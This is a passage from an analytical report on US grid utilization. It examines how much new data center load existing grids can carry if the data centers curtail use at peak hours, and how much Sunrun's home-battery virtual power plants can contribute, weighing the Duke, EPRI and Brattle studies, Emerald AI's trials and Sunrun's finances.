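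Those requests could be very large. Dominion's utilities in Virginia and South Carolina plan to spend about $65 billion through 2030, 45% of it on transmission and distribution. If a utility asked to expand a substation that is full for only twenty hours a year, opponents could point to its own filing and ask whether batteries would be enough. In its annual report, the commission must analyze such alternatives, including storage, virtual power plants and devices that redirect power.

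Kerr doubts that the law will work as intended. Utilization depends on temperature, wind, the mix of customers and the age of the equipment, so he thinks regulators will find it hard to compare systems. He also objects that utilities help define "optimal", which he called "effectively letting utilities grade their own papers". Molly Knoll of Align Energy Advisors, which supported the law, replied that utilities only provide the information and that regulators and other parties can challenge it. She also said there would be several measures rather than one.

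Knoll has the better case for requiring the data, because without it outsiders can't check a utility's claim that it needs to build. Kerr's objection is stronger against the timelines. A higher number often isn't better, so a regulator needs to be confident that an increase would help before ordering a utility to make one.

### The Utilize Coalition and the 50% figure

Much of the push for such laws comes from the Utilize Coalition, which started in 2026 and lobbies state governments. Its members include Tesla, Google, the air-conditioning company Carrier, Renew Home, the data center developer Verrus, the energy company Sparkfund and the nonprofit GridLab, according to Microgrid Knowledge's *Utilize Coalition Boasts Big Tech Names Aiming to Make Better Use* (2026). SPAN, which makes electrical panels that manage a home's power use, also took part in the launch. It is unclear which of them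 fund the coalition, or how much they contribute.

Several of the coalition's members would profit from its success. Tesla sells batteries, Renew Home gets paid for adjusting thermostats, and Google needs grid connections for its data centers. Tesla and Renew Home are also Sunrun's partners in the offer of 16 GW from household devices. The coalition's numbers therefore don't provide an independent check on Powell's. *The Untapped Grid* (2026), The Brattle Group's widely quoted study of how fuller use of the grid could affect electricity rates, isn't a fully independent check either. The coalition and GridLab commissioned it, and coalition members reviewed a draft.

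The coalition set out its own approach to measurement in a white paper, *Beyond Peak*, which it summarizes in Utilize Coalition's *Defining Grid Utilization*. Planners have traditionally asked whether a piece of equipment can handle its highest load. The coalition wants utilities to report how much they use their equipment over time as well, with a common definition for transmission and distribution. In its simplest form, a measure of this type looks like a capacity factor for wires:

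utilization = energy carried ÷ (capacity × hours in the period)

The coalition sensibly says that utilities should use the result alongside other measures to find where existing equipment can do more and where they need to build. In *Looking beyond peak*, an opinion piece published in October, the coalition's founder and executive director, Ian Magruder, called current utilization an opportunity rather than a problem (Magruder, 2026).

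The grid runs at roughly half its capacity on average, and Latitude Media gives the same figure for most of the year. On the hottest evenings it runs much closer to full. Magruder told a webinar about the Brattle study that the grid was running at half capacity "at any given hour", according to Utility Dive, but that can't be true of those evenings. If it were, utilities could connect a great many data centers right away without batteries, curtailment or any other flexibility.

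At the launch, Magruder compared the grid to an airplane that flies full only a few times a year. The comparison is helpful up to a point, but a utility, unlike an airline, generally can't turn customers away on its busiest day unless some have agreed in advance to wait. Magruder's estimate that the system has 75 to 250 GW of extra capacity is hard to interpret without knowing how often, and for how long, the new customers would have to cut their use.

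An average also hides differences between places. Two substations running at 90% and 10% average out to 50%, but the spare capacity at the second doesn't help a developer who wants to connect to the first. Averages can also mislead when people compare regions. Kerr noted that California's grid has lower utilization than PJM or MISO, the operator for much of the Midwest, partly because it has more wind and solar power. A solar farm counts as unused capacity all night, even though no operator could call on it then unless Overview's satellites work.

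Utilization can rise even when a utility builds the new plants that the coalition hopes to avoid. The invented grid starts at 52%. If its 5 GW of data centers never cut back and the utility builds the extra plants, the average load is 65 GW on about 121 GW of plants, so utilization rises to 54%. If the data centers stay off the grid's peak and nobody builds anything, it reaches about 56%. A regulator looking only at utilization would see progress in both cases, but in the first case someone has to pay for the new plants.

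## How much new load could the grid carry if data centers cut back at peak hours?

*Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, Duke University, February 2025) estimates that the existing US grid could serve nearly 100 GW of new data centers if they gave up about 0.5% of their electricity over a year. This is the best-known estimate, and it started the current debate about flexible data centers. Later studies mostly agree with the arithmetic but are less optimistic about using the spare capacity, because data centers would have to stop drawing from the grid almost completely in a few hours of the year, and because many developers want to build where there is little spare capacity.

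### The Duke method

Norris and colleagues used hourly demand records from 2016 through 2024 for 22 balancing authorities, the organizations that keep supply and demand equal within an area. Some of them, like PJM, cover many states, and others cover a single utility. Together they serve about 95% of peak load in the lower 48 states. For each one, the researchers took these steps:

1. They found the highest summer demand and the highest winter demand in the nine years and treated each as the limit for its season. Spring and autumn months took the limit of the nearer season.
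2. They added the same amount of new load to every hour.
3. Wherever the total exceeded the limit, they counted the excess as curtailment.
4. They divided each year's curtailed energy by what the new load would have used at full power all year, and averaged the result over the nine years.
5. They adjusted the size of the new load until that average matched a chosen rate, such as 0.5%.

For a new load L, existing demand D and a seasonal limit P, the calculation is:

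cut in any hour = D + L − P, or zero if that is negative

curtailment rate = all the cuts in a year ÷ (L × 8,760 hours)

The seasonal limits make the estimate more cautious than a single annual peak would. California's demand is highest in summer, but about 92% of its curtailment hours fall in winter, when the limit is lower.

| Share of the new load's energy cut | New load the grid could serve | PJM's part | Hours a year with some cut | Average length of a cut |
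|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 13 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 18 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 24 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |

At a curtailment rate of 0.5%, PJM has the most headroom of the 22 balancing authorities, followed by MISO with 15 GW. The 215 GW total that also circulates is for a 5% rate, which would mean cuts in 1,848 hours, about a fifth of the year.

Most of the cuts are shallow. In 88% of the affected hours, the new load keeps at least half its power. A curtailment rate of 0.5% equals about 44 hours a year at zero power, or an average cut of about a quarter over 177 hours. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) accordingly describes the task as cutting power by roughly 25% for up to 200 hours a year, which it calls "far less than 1% of the time". In fact, 200 hours is 2.3% of a year, though the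 energy lost is less than 1% of the annual total.

### A small case

Suppose that on the invented grid from earlier, with its planned peak of 100 GW, existing demand passes 95 GW in only 40 hours a year. If the 5 GW of new data centers cut back by an average of 2 GW in those hours, they give up 80 GWh, or about 0.18% of the 43,800 GWh they would use at full power all year.

If demand reaches 100 GW in one of those hours, the grid has no capacity left for the data centers, and they have to cut all 5 GW. The same happens in the Duke calculation, where the limit is the highest demand on record for the season. In the hour that set the record, the cut equals the entire new load, whatever its size.

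Adding another 5 GW takes far more curtailment than the first 5 GW did. Suppose demand is between 90 and 95 GW in another 160 hours, averaging 92 GW. With 10 GW of data centers, the cut averages 2 GW in those 160 hours and 7 GW in the original 40. The total is 600 GWh, which is about 0.68% of what the data centers would otherwise use and more than seven times the curtailment for 5 GW.

### How deep the cuts go

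*Siting and Curtailment Depth Limit the Grid Headroom* (Johnson, Blanford and Bistline, November 2026) is the most thorough test of the Duke figures so far. Two of its three authors work at the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a nonprofit funded largely by utilities. The paper uses a model that simulates power plants, storage and the transmission lines between 16 US regions hour by hour. It kept the country's power plants and batteries at 2024 levels, added between 10 and 150 GW of constant load, and had the model place that load where it would need the fewest cuts.

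At 100 GW, the new load lost 0.5% of its energy, almost exactly the Duke result. The first 10 GW needed no cuts, because grid batteries, mainly in California, Texas and the southern mountain states, could shift their output into the tightest hour. At 50 GW, no region needed cuts in more than 20 hours of the year or for longer than eight hours at a time. But 14 of the 16 regions had at least one hour when the new load had to drop by more than 90%.

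At 100 GW of new load, Johnson and colleagues found that the average region needed cuts in 146 hours. The cuts exceeded 25% in 66 of those hours, 50% in 26 and 90% in three. The longest single event averaged 13 hours across regions and lasted 43 hours in the worst region.

In both studies, most cuts are shallow, but the few deep ones determine whether the grid needs another power plant. If the 5 GW load on the hypothetical grid can cut only a quarter of its power, the peak still rises by 3.75 GW. Somebody then has to build plants to supply that amount or find other customers who will cut back in the same hours.

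The AI Energy Management Alliance, a coalition that Emerald AI, Google and Nvidia launched in September 2026, also uses a figure of roughly 100 GW. Johnson and colleagues think that is about twice what the grid could take within practical limits, even with ideal siting. They call their results upper bounds, mainly because their model has no transmission limits inside each region. But they also assume that no region had spare capacity in 2024 and leave out cuts by factories or electric vehicle owners, and both choices lower the estimate.

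### Transmission and location

Norris and colleagues did not model transmission, and they warned that a large load could overload local lines even if it did not add to the regional peak. *Flexible Data Centers* (Brancucci, Cutler and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem with real network data from one utility in PJM, testing a 500 MW data center at each of six possible sites.

Two of the sites had room for the whole load. At the other four, only 154 to 326 MW was available in every hour of the year, but the data center exceeded its local limit in just 7 to 35 hours. At the tightest site, the cuts reached 281 MW, and one lasted 16 hours. A shortage of power plants across PJM added about 32 hours of cuts a year, in two or three spells of extreme weather. Brancucci and colleagues estimate that a data center that accepts these cuts and pays for its own capacity could reach full operation three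 to five years sooner than one that waits for upgrades.

That is good evidence that a full line doesn't have to stop a project, but it covers a small area. All six sites lie within about 125 miles of each other. The researchers also tested them one at a time, so the results don't show what happens when several developers want the same spare capacity. The modeled data centers make better use of existing lines, but they also add a lot of equipment. At the least constrained of the four sites, the plan includes enough on-site gas generators to make up a small power plant (more than 200 MW), mostly to meet PJM's capacity requirement.

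Google paid for this study and reviewed it before publication. Norris also took an energy policy job at Google, according to Latitude Media, but only after the Duke study.

Location matters even more nationally. Johnson and colleagues compared two ways to place the 49 GW of new data center load that EPRI expects between 2024 and 2030. If developers build where they have announced, about 13 GW would go to the South Atlantic region, which includes Virginia, compared with less than 4 GW under the model's placement. With the announced locations and no new power plants, data centers in that region would lose about 2% of their energy, spread over more than 550 hours a year. With the model's placement, no region would lose more than 0.1%.

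### Outages, shared heat waves and growth

The Duke method assumes that a grid can serve its record demand in any hour of the season. Norris and colleagues consider this cautious, because operators keep reserve capacity above that record. But those reserves cover breakdowns, and the more hours a grid runs close to its limit, the more likely it is that a breakdown will happen during one of them. The method also applies the summer limit to April, May, September and October, when many plants are out for repairs. The EPRI model allows for outages by capping the yearly output of gas and coal plants at 90% of the maximum, but it doesn't simulate individual failures.

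On grids with a lot of solar power, the riskiest hour may also come after sunset, when demand is already below its peak. Norris and colleagues acknowledge that a study of peak demand alone can miss this risk.

Adding up 22 separate results could also overstate the total, because a grid may have met its record demand partly with power from its neighbors. If those neighbors have filled their own headroom with data centers, they may have little to send during a heat wave that covers all of them. Johnson and colleagues model trade between regions, but they use only 2024 weather, so their results don't account for a rarer, more widespread heat wave.

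Also, headroom used by one new load is no longer available to others. Norris and colleagues cite a federal forecast that peak load will grow by 128 GW by 2029, slightly more than the total headroom they found at a 1% rate. Neither their study nor EPRI's reserves headroom for electric cars, new factories or data centers that already have contracts. Dominion's data center contracts in Virginia alone total about twice the headroom in all of PJM at that rate.

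In a June 2026 opinion piece for Utility Dive, Shanthi Muthiah and Himali Parmar of the consultancy ICF estimated that the power plants PJM can realistically add by 2030 would support about 13.5 GW of new load with guaranteed service, less than half of what PJM forecasts. They wrote that the grid could in theory take another 30 GW from data centers that cut their power use for an average of about 80 hours a year. In extreme conditions, the cuts could exceed 300 or 400 hours, not counting any required by limits on local lines. PJM had earlier forecast a need for 5 GW of flexible load by 2030, which Norris described to Latitude Media as "fairly conservative".

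Norris and colleagues warned readers not to conclude that flexibility could replace new peaking plants or a larger grid. A second Duke team, Martin Ross and Jackson Ewing, modeled what utilities would build over the next five to ten years. According to the Nicholas Institute's *Key Takeaways* (2026), flexible data centers reduced investment in new combined-cycle gas plants by 10 to 50%, with the low end for data centers that avoid only 1% of peak hours. Moving computing around the country to follow cheap power saved more than delaying it. This supports Al-Shakarchi's claim that better use of existing equipment means building less, but even in the most favorable case, utilities would still make half of the investment in those gas plants.

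Using old plants more also means burning more coal and gas in the short run. In the EPRI model, new load caused up to 24% less carbon dioxide per unit of electricity when utilities could build new plants to serve it. The second Duke team found that emissions might rise at first but would generally be lower in the long term, because flexibility leads utilities to build fewer gas plants.

### Can data centers make the cuts?

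A data center can reduce its demand on the grid by computing less or supplying some of its own power. *Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA Launch Alliance*, a post on Nvidia's blog (Parker, 2026), says the new alliance wants requirements based on results, such as how fast a data center cuts its demand and how long the cut lasts, rather than on the equipment used.

Emerald AI, a start-up that Nvidia has invested in, makes software that reduces a data center's computing. It can lower the power limit on each chip, pause a job after saving its progress, or give a job fewer chips. Lowering the power limit slightly slows many jobs only a little, but lowering it further slows them noticeably, and training a new model slows down more than running a finished one.

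Colangelo and colleagues, most of whom work for Emerald, tested the software in May 2025 on 256 Nvidia chips at an Oracle data center in Phoenix. Two local utilities set the requirements. On two days, the cluster had to cut its power by 25% for three hours, with 15 minutes to ramp down and 15 to ramp back up. It met the target both times. The team ran 33 experiments in all, with 212 computing jobs, and reported that every job stayed within its agreed performance limits.

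Those limits allowed a lot of slowing. The team sorted jobs into four classes, which could lose 0%, 10%, 25% or 50% of their average speed over three to six hours, and most training jobs were in the 50% class. The software did not slow real-time work, such as answering users' questions. This work took up between 0% and 44% of the machines in the four mixes of jobs the team tested. A data center that mainly serves users could have a higher share, and its other jobs would then have to slow down more to reach the same 25% cut in power.

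The trial was also very small. At 400 watts per chip, 256 chips draw about 100 kilowatts, so the cut was around 25 kilowatts, roughly what five home batteries can deliver. The researchers measured only the chips' power, not the building's total, which includes cooling.

A London trial in December 2025 tested deeper and longer power cuts, using 96 newer Nvidia chips. Over five days, the partners sent the data center more than 200 simulated requests to reduce power, some lasting up to 10 hours, and the software cut power by up to 40%. In one test it cut 30% in about 30 seconds. These results come from the partners' own announcement, National Grid's *UK-first trial of AI Grid Technology* (2026), which reports that critical work continued as normal. National Grid's investment arm, like Nvidia's, owns part of Emerald.

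By mid-2026 Emerald and Nvidia had completed five live demonstrations at commercial data centers, according to the City of Santa Clara. The city's municipal utility is planning a pilot of several megawatts with the two companies. SiliconANGLE reported in August that a California data center had "flexed its entire load" during high demand. That could mean the load dropped to zero, or only that the software controlled the whole building at once. The largest test will be a 96 MW Nvidia site in Virginia, which Fortune (2026) said in March would open later in the year.

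The trials make it fairly clear that software can deliver a precise cut of 25 to 40% for several hours when much of the work can be delayed. *Shift or curtail?* (2026) similarly estimates that a very large data center could cut its power use by about a quarter for several hours. In EPRI's 100 GW case, a 25% cut would be enough in 80 of the 146 hours. In the other 66, the data center would need to use another source of power or shut down more of its machines.

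Moving jobs to another region could allow deeper cuts, including for real-time work. The other region would need idle chips and couldn't be short of power at the same time. Colangelo and colleagues left this approach for future research.

### Batteries and backup generators

On-site power can cover a cut of any depth if the equipment is large enough. Most events in these studies are short enough for a four-hour battery, but it would run out a quarter of the way through a 16-hour event. Brancucci and colleagues therefore combined batteries with gas generators and somewhat slower computing, even at their least constrained site. Slowing computing could have met the line limit there on its own, but with no margin for error.

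Most large data centers already have diesel generators for blackouts. Running them at peak hours would need little new equipment, but the exhaust is dirty, and air permits often restrict their use outside emergencies. Sightline Climate reported that during an early hot spell in May 2026, PJM nearly had data centers disconnected and moved to their backup generators.

A sudden, unplanned switch to backup power can endanger the grid. Data centers often disconnect automatically when the voltage dips, which leaves the grid with too much supply. *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Savalia, 2026) describes how PJM lost 3 GW of data center load within seconds in 2026. An unplanned drop that fast is an emergency, but an operator can plan around a 3 GW cut spread over 15 minutes at a time it chose.

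### Why operators refuse, and why some agree

The main reason for a data center to refuse to cut back is the revenue it loses when chips sit idle. *Job-Level Workload Allocation for Data Centers Under Flexible Interconnections* (2026) notes that a data center's computing is worth far more than its electricity. If a chip draws 1 kilowatt, including cooling, and rents for $2 an hour, a megawatt-hour supports $2,000 of computing, while the electricity might cost $80. A utility that offered $500 for each megawatt-hour cut would be paying about six times the price of the electricity but covering only about a quarter of the company's loss.

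Bitcoin miners are more willing to cut back because their computing is worth less. Norris and colleagues mention a mining company in Texas that at times cut its load by 95%, and in one month earned more from the grid for cutting back than from mining.

AI companies have a different reason to agree, since flexibility may get them connected sooner. A data center that waits a year for a connection loses a year of computing, as much as it would lose in 200 years of cuts at 0.5% a year. The wait is especially expensive now, with Google's cloud revenue up 63% in the year to early 2026, according to figures in Construction Dive. A data center that already has guaranteed service wouldn't get this benefit, so the offer appeals mainly to new projects.

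Even developers of new data centers worry about bad years, when a company that planned for 80 hours of cuts may face 400. Its customers' contracts may not allow any cuts. Data center companies have therefore asked for a cap on the hours. Utilities and consumer groups object that households would have less reliable power once the cap was reached.

A data center can also pay other electricity customers to cut back in its place. ICF consultants writing in Utility Dive put the cost of on-site generation at more than $100 a year per kilowatt of capacity. An Oklahoma utility has bought the same reduction in grid demand from its other customers for $32.

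## What can home batteries contribute?

Home batteries can supply part of a grid's load for two or three hours, about as long as the average cut in power use in the Duke study. California households have already done this on a large scale. But batteries can't supply a data center around the clock, and Sunrun has done most of its demonstrations in California, far from Virginia's data centers. Sunrun's largest data center deal doesn't yet require anyone to buy anything.

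### From the contract to the payment

In a virtual power plant, households let a company such as Sunrun or Tesla discharge their batteries at certain times. They usually keep a share of the energy, often about a fifth, for power cuts. The company enrolls thousands of these batteries as a group in a program run by a utility, a grid operator or a state, which decides when to use them.

Two programs drew on California's home batteries on 9 September 2026. Bonner explains that the state's Demand Side Grid Support program triggers a discharge when the day-ahead wholesale price exceeds $200 per megawatt-hour. The utility PG&E activated the other, the Emergency Load Reduction Program, because of the heatwave. A day's notice lets the companies make sure that rooftop panels fill the batteries by the afternoon.

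When the event starts, software signals each battery over the internet to discharge. The battery supplies its own house first, and any surplus flows to the neighbors. Meters record the result, the program pays the company, and the company pays the household. Tesla's *Energy Support* page advertises up to $350 a year for each Powerwall home battery in the state program. Tesla stopped enrolling new customers in that program in March 2026 and now directs customers to the emergency program.

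Unlike a battery, a smart thermostat has no energy to send out. The operator may cool the house early and then let it warm by a few degrees during the peak. This reduces demand most in the first hour, and the effect fades as the air conditioner has to start again.

Suppose 25,000 homes each draw 3 kW on a hot evening, mostly for air conditioning. If every home's battery discharges at 4 kW, each home stops drawing power from the grid and sends 1 kW to its neighbors. The load on the grid falls by 100 MW, so a 100 MW data center elsewhere on the same grid can run at full power without raising peak demand. The data center uses power from the plants that would otherwise have served those homes, so this only works if the lines between those plants and the data center have spare capacity.

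### How far 5 GWh goes

Sunrun had 5 GWh of storage and about 1.06 million subscribers on 30 September 2026. Most subscribers have only solar panels. *What Sunrun (RUN) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (Griffin, 2026) reports that the company had installed just over 284,000 systems with batteries, so roughly 27% of subscribers could take part, with an average of about 17.6 kWh each.

Powell's phrase "gigawatt-hours of energy" is therefore accurate. But if owners keep a fifth of the stored energy for backup, the batteries could supply a 1 GW data center for four hours instead of five.

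Total US battery capacity passed 200 GWh in the third quarter of 2026, according to trade figures in Joule Post's *US Battery Storage Passes 200 GWh as Third-Quarter Installations Hit 14.3 GWh* (2026). Sunrun's fleet makes up about 2.5% of that. The country added nearly three times the capacity of Sunrun's fleet in those three months, mostly in large installations.

Power output sets another limit. In June 2025, Sunrun (2025) put the peak output of 130,000 enrolled batteries at 650 MW, or 5 kW each. At that rate, all 284,000 systems could deliver about 1.4 GW, but they would drain their 4 GWh in less than three hours.

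Many of them aren't available for that. Those 130,000 batteries were over two thirds of the fleet at the time, by Sunrun's count. Three months later, about half of its customers with storage (106,000 of 217,000) were enrolled in its grid programs, according to TaiyangNews' *Sunrun Sails Through In Q3 2025; Reiterates Guidance*. Some homes have more than one battery, which may explain part of the difference. Enrollment has since grown quickly in California, where the program covers more than 110,000 batteries and added over 80,000 households in the first half of 2026, according to Solar Builder's *Sunrun expands U.S.’s largest residential distributed power plant* (2026).

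Home batteries can relieve local bottlenecks that a distant power plant couldn't, but only if they are in the right place. A battery in Los Angeles can't relieve a substation in Virginia. Sunrun (2026) announced in February that more than 1,000 of its customers had exported power to relieve constrained parts of PG&E's local network, with the aim of helping PG&E delay or avoid upgrades. The announcement comes from the two companies involved, and a thousand homes can supply only about 5 MW.

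How much home batteries can contribute depends most on how long an event lasts. Suppose a 100 MW data center has to stop drawing from the grid, and software can cut its power use by a quarter. Home batteries then have to replace the other 75 MW. If each one holds 13 kWh and keeps a fifth in reserve, covering three hours takes about 22,000 batteries. Covering 16 hours, the length of the longest event in the study of a PJM utility, takes about 115,000, because each battery has to spread the same energy over more hours. That is too many homes for one medium-sized data center, so generators or deeper computing cuts would probably have to cover the long events.

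### The California discharge

The discharge on 9 September, the best test so far, peaked at more than 580 MW during a three-hour evening period. About 110,000 Powerwalls, more than half of them Sunrun's, supplied 517 MW. Sunrun also dispatched over 30,000 batteries from other makers, which supplied the remaining 63 MW.

The average over the three hours must have been lower than the peak. At 517 MW, each Powerwall was delivering about 4.7 kW, which would use 14 kWh over three hours. A Powerwall 3 holds about 13 kWh, according to Energy-Storage.News' *Sunrun quadruples California VPP from 2024 to 2025* (2025). If owners kept a fifth of that in reserve, the Powerwalls could have averaged at most about 380 MW, unless late sunshine was recharging them. A grid operator that needs steady output all evening would have to plan on the lower number.

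In July, Sunrun (2026) promised up to 425 MW in California for the summer, and Powell later told investors that the company had dispatched a record 434 MW in a single event. The 434 MW was presumably Sunrun's share of the September discharge. However, Sunrun set its own target, and both figures are peaks.

In an earlier test on 29 July 2025, more than 100,000 home batteries discharged for two hours and supplied 539 MW by PG&E's count, according to Latitude Media's *Running the numbers on Tesla and Sunrun’s massive California VPP test*. Energy-Storage.News' *Tesla, Sunrun hail ‘win-win for the household and the grid’* (2025) reported that the Brattle Group noted a "visible reduction in net load" on the state's grid. The 2026 event involved up to 40% more batteries but produced only about 8% more power. Its extra hour probably explains some of this, since batteries must run at lower power to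 last longer.

On the evening after the record, the utility Southern California Edison asked for another three hours of power, and the companies supplied more than 140 MW from additional batteries. They add the two results and say they could have delivered over 720 MW at once. That is plausible, but because the second event used other batteries, it doesn't show how well the same batteries would perform on two hot days in a row.

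The batteries would probably have supplied some of the 580 MW without any program. Many Californians with solar panels use their batteries in the evening, when electricity from the grid costs most. If a battery would have supplied 2 kW to its own house anyway and delivers 4.7 kW during an event, the program has added only 2.7 kW. The grid still benefits from the full 4.7 kW, but a planner may have already included the first 2 kW in the demand forecast.

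The 580 MW discharge was also small for California, at just over 1% of the state's record demand of about 52 GW in 2022. Even so, that much power is meaningful in a tight hour, when an operator may need a few hundred more megawatts.

### Reliability and cost

Grid planners need less backup for a large group of batteries than for a single power plant of the same capacity, provided the batteries fail independently. If each of 100,000 such batteries has a 95% chance of responding, the group will almost always deliver very close to 95% of its capacity. A gas plant with a 95% chance of running will usually deliver all of its capacity but occasionally none.

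But the failures aren't fully independent. A software fault, a cyberattack or a widespread internet outage could stop much of the fleet at once. Owners also tend to want to keep their batteries full at the same time, such as before a big storm.

Winter demand is harder for home batteries to meet than demand in a California summer. PJM's worst recent generation shortage came on a December morning, hours after the sun had last shone. Batteries there would have to recharge from the grid overnight, during the same cold spell, when demand can stay high until morning. The California results, though good evidence for hot evenings in sunny places, are therefore weak evidence for a freezing morning in Virginia.

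The best-known cost comparison is the Brattle Group's *Real Reliability* (2023), which Google commissioned. It estimated the yearly net cost of 400 MW of dependable capacity for a typical utility:

| Source of capacity | Net cost per kilowatt per year |
|---|---|
| Virtual power plant | $43 |
| Large grid battery | $69 |
| Gas peaking plant | $99 |

The virtual power plant in that study also included thermostats, water heaters and electric car chargers, which cost less than batteries to enroll. The study doesn't give a separate price for home batteries. Google also has an interest in the study's findings.

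As a rough check, Tesla's advertised payment of $350 a year per Powerwall comes to about $74 per kilowatt, at 4.7 kW each. That excludes the companies' own share and the cost of running the program. The $74 is close to Brattle's figure for a large grid battery and below the cost of a gas peaker, although the gas plant can run all night if it has fuel.

These figures make sense only for batteries that somebody has already bought or would buy for other reasons. A new home battery typically costs several times as much per kilowatt-hour as a large one at a substation, because a crew has to visit each house and wire the battery there. A utility that only wants storage would generally build the large one. Paying for new home batteries is reasonable if households cover part of the price in return for backup power and lower bills, or if the batteries can be installed quickly where a large project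 would wait years for a grid connection.

### The data center deals

Besides the California programs, which serve the grid in general, Sunrun has three arrangements aimed at data centers. They are at very different stages.

| Arrangement | Size | Stage | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| California grid programs | 434 MW at Sunrun's peak | In operation | State and utility programs |
| Framework with Tesla and Renew Home | 16.8 GW on paper | Non-binding letter of intent | No customer named |
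| Voltus agreement | No size given | Signed by August 2026 | Voltus, whose customers include Google |
| Computing hardware in homes | No size given | Pilot | No customer named |

The framework is by far the largest. Sunrun's June announcement (2026) describes hundreds of thousands of home batteries run by Sunrun and Tesla, together with more than 8 million thermostats and other devices that Renew Home manages. Nearly all of this equipment already exists, and the companies say they could build several more gigawatts.

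The counting method makes the 16 GW total look larger than it is. According to a footnote, the battery figure is rated capacity and the thermostat figure is the load that thermostats could shift for one hour. A Powerwall 3 has a rated output of up to 11.5 kW, which would empty it in little more than an hour, and in September the Powerwalls that took part averaged less than half that output at their peak. The total also depends on the owners taking part. A grid operator that wanted steady supply for three or four hours would get much less than 16 GW, perhaps only a third.

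Far less capacity is ready in the places where data centers are waiting. The companies say they have more than 300 MW available for immediate use in Virginia and expect to have 500 MW by 2030. Even 500 MW would be only about 1% of the roughly 48.5 GW in Dominion's data center contracts in the state. For all of PJM, the companies have offered a little over 1 GW through the grid operator's proposed emergency process for buying capacity. The 16 GW is the national total, although *US data centre power goes distributed* (Touriño Jacobo, 2026) places all of it in PJM.

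The June announcement called the framework an "agreement to deliver", and investors responded by pushing Sunrun's shares up 21.2% that day, according to the index in Renewable Energy Industry's *Electricity for AI Data Centers* (2026). In its results six weeks later, Sunrun (2026) called the framework a "non-binding letter of intent".

The Voltus deal is smaller but closer to a real sale. Voltus pays homes and businesses to cut their demand and sells those reductions to large customers that want to bring their own capacity. Google is funding a three-year contract for Voltus to supply it with 100 MW in PJM. Sunrun will contribute part of its fleet in PJM and MISO to Voltus's programs. Touriño Jacobo doesn't report how many megawatts that involves, or whether any of Sunrun's batteries will serve the Google contract. That contract shows that a hyperscaler will pay for this type of capacity,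 at least at the scale of one fairly small data center.

The pilot that Sunrun announced in July instead puts computing hardware into homes that already have the company's panels and batteries. Martucci reports that Sunrun is expanding it. The hardware adds to those homes' electricity demand, although their panels and batteries can cover some of it. If each home could host 2 kW of computing, matching a 100 MW data center would take 50,000 homes. Home internet connections are too slow for training a large model across thousands of houses, so the hardware would more likely run small jobs, such as answering users' questions with a model that fits on one machine.

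Sunrun was still pitching to hyperscalers in late November, which suggests it is looking for its first large direct customer. A contract for even 100 MW from a single buyer would be much stronger evidence of demand than the 16 GW figure.

### Why Sunrun needs the business

Sunrun has good reasons to look for new income. It added 19,793 subscribers in the second quarter of 2026, 31% fewer than a year earlier, and just over 24,000 in the third. Its shares lost 51.7% of their value between January and 5 November, according to FinancialContent's *Why is Sunrun (RUN) stock rocketing higher today* (2026).

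Sunrun reported a third-quarter profit of $153.2 million for its shareholders. This figure can be a poor guide to how the whole business did, because accounting rules assign much of the losses to outside investors, who help fund Sunrun's systems in return for tax benefits. In the second quarter, Sunrun reported a profit of $115.2 million for shareholders even though the business as a whole lost $208.2 million. It paid $264.4 million in net interest that quarter, more than seven times its operating income, and owed about $14.5 billion on debts secured by its systems.

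Managers prefer their own measure, "cash generation", which includes money raised by borrowing against new systems. Sunrun (2026) reported cash generation of $377 million for 2025 and forecast $250 million to $450 million for 2026. The company has since lowered that forecast twice, most recently to about $200 million, not counting some early equipment purchases. Griffin reports that lower installation volumes were the main reason.

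Sunrun's business depends on federal tax credits. Because Sunrun owns the systems it leases, it can claim a credit that averaged 44% of a system's eligible cost in the second quarter. It sold $306.5 million of credits to other companies that quarter, equal to more than half of its revenue from customer agreements and incentives. On a system with an eligible cost of $40,000, a 44% credit is worth $17,600. By comparison, Sunrun estimated that it kept about $3,700 in upfront value, after costs, from each new customer in the third quarter.

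Without the credit, most new systems would therefore lose money at current prices. In 2025, Congress ended the credit for homeowners who buy their own systems after that year. Under the same law, leased solar panels qualify only if construction began by 4 July 2026 or the system is running by the end of 2027, while the credit for batteries lasts into the 2030s. Sunrun has spent $100 million this year buying equipment early to protect its claim to the credit. It has also warned that it may have to repay fund investors if the tax authorities decide it has overvalued its systems.

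The midterms may help home batteries. Investors expect a Democratic Congress to protect clean energy credits more strongly, according to Insider Monkey's *Why Sunrun’s (RUN) Battery Network Matters as Subscriber Additions Fall*, though the president could veto an extension. Meanwhile, insurance for the credits has become more expensive, and new systems in California will face property tax from January 2027.

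All this makes the data center business attractive to Sunrun, since renting out batteries it has already installed requires no new credit and little new debt. These conditions also affect how much capacity the company can offer. Sunrun expects to double its capacity by the end of 2028. If that refers to storage, it would have to add about 0.56 GWh a quarter, up from roughly 0.4 GWh in the third quarter of 2026, and the fleet may well grow more slowly than the company expects.

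### Households without batteries

Critics object that these programs pay people who are already better off. A household generally needs its own roof to have solar panels and a battery, and about a third of American households rent. If a utility raises rates to pay battery owners, renters help pay for a benefit they can't get. Taxpayers have already covered much of the cost of each new leased system through the federal tax credit.

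Sunrun responds that a subscription requires no upfront payment, so customers don't need savings to get a battery. That widens access among homeowners but doesn't help most renters. Thermostat programs reach more people because many apartments have their own air conditioning.

Everyone on the grid benefits if the batteries cost less than the power plant they replace. In a study for Sunrun and Tesla, Brattle estimated that California's programs could save up to $206 million by 2028, after payments to participants. Spread evenly over the state's households, that would be about $15 each, which most people wouldn't notice even if the estimate is right.

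Whether customers without batteries benefit also depends on how much of the discharge would have happened without the program. Suppose a program pays $74 per kilowatt and avoids a gas plant that costs $99 per kilowatt. Customers without batteries save money if all of that power is additional. If the batteries would have supplied half of it anyway, the program is paying $148 for each additional kilowatt, and those customers pay more than they would have for the plant. Programs can reduce this problem by paying only for output above what a battery normally supplies, though this makes joining less attractive.

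Other people may object that families shouldn't have to give up backup power so that a technology company can run its chips. Participation is voluntary and owners get paid, which weakens this objection as long as the contract clearly states how much charge is kept in reserve and lets customers opt out before a storm. The objection matters more for subscribers who don't own their battery and may not have read what they agreed to.

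Ratepayer advocates want data centers to pay for home battery programs. If a hyperscaler paid the full cost of a new program, other customers would not have to, and the program could include efficiency work in rented homes. Federal taxpayers would still pay for the tax credit on the leased systems.

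## Could satellites run solar farms at night?

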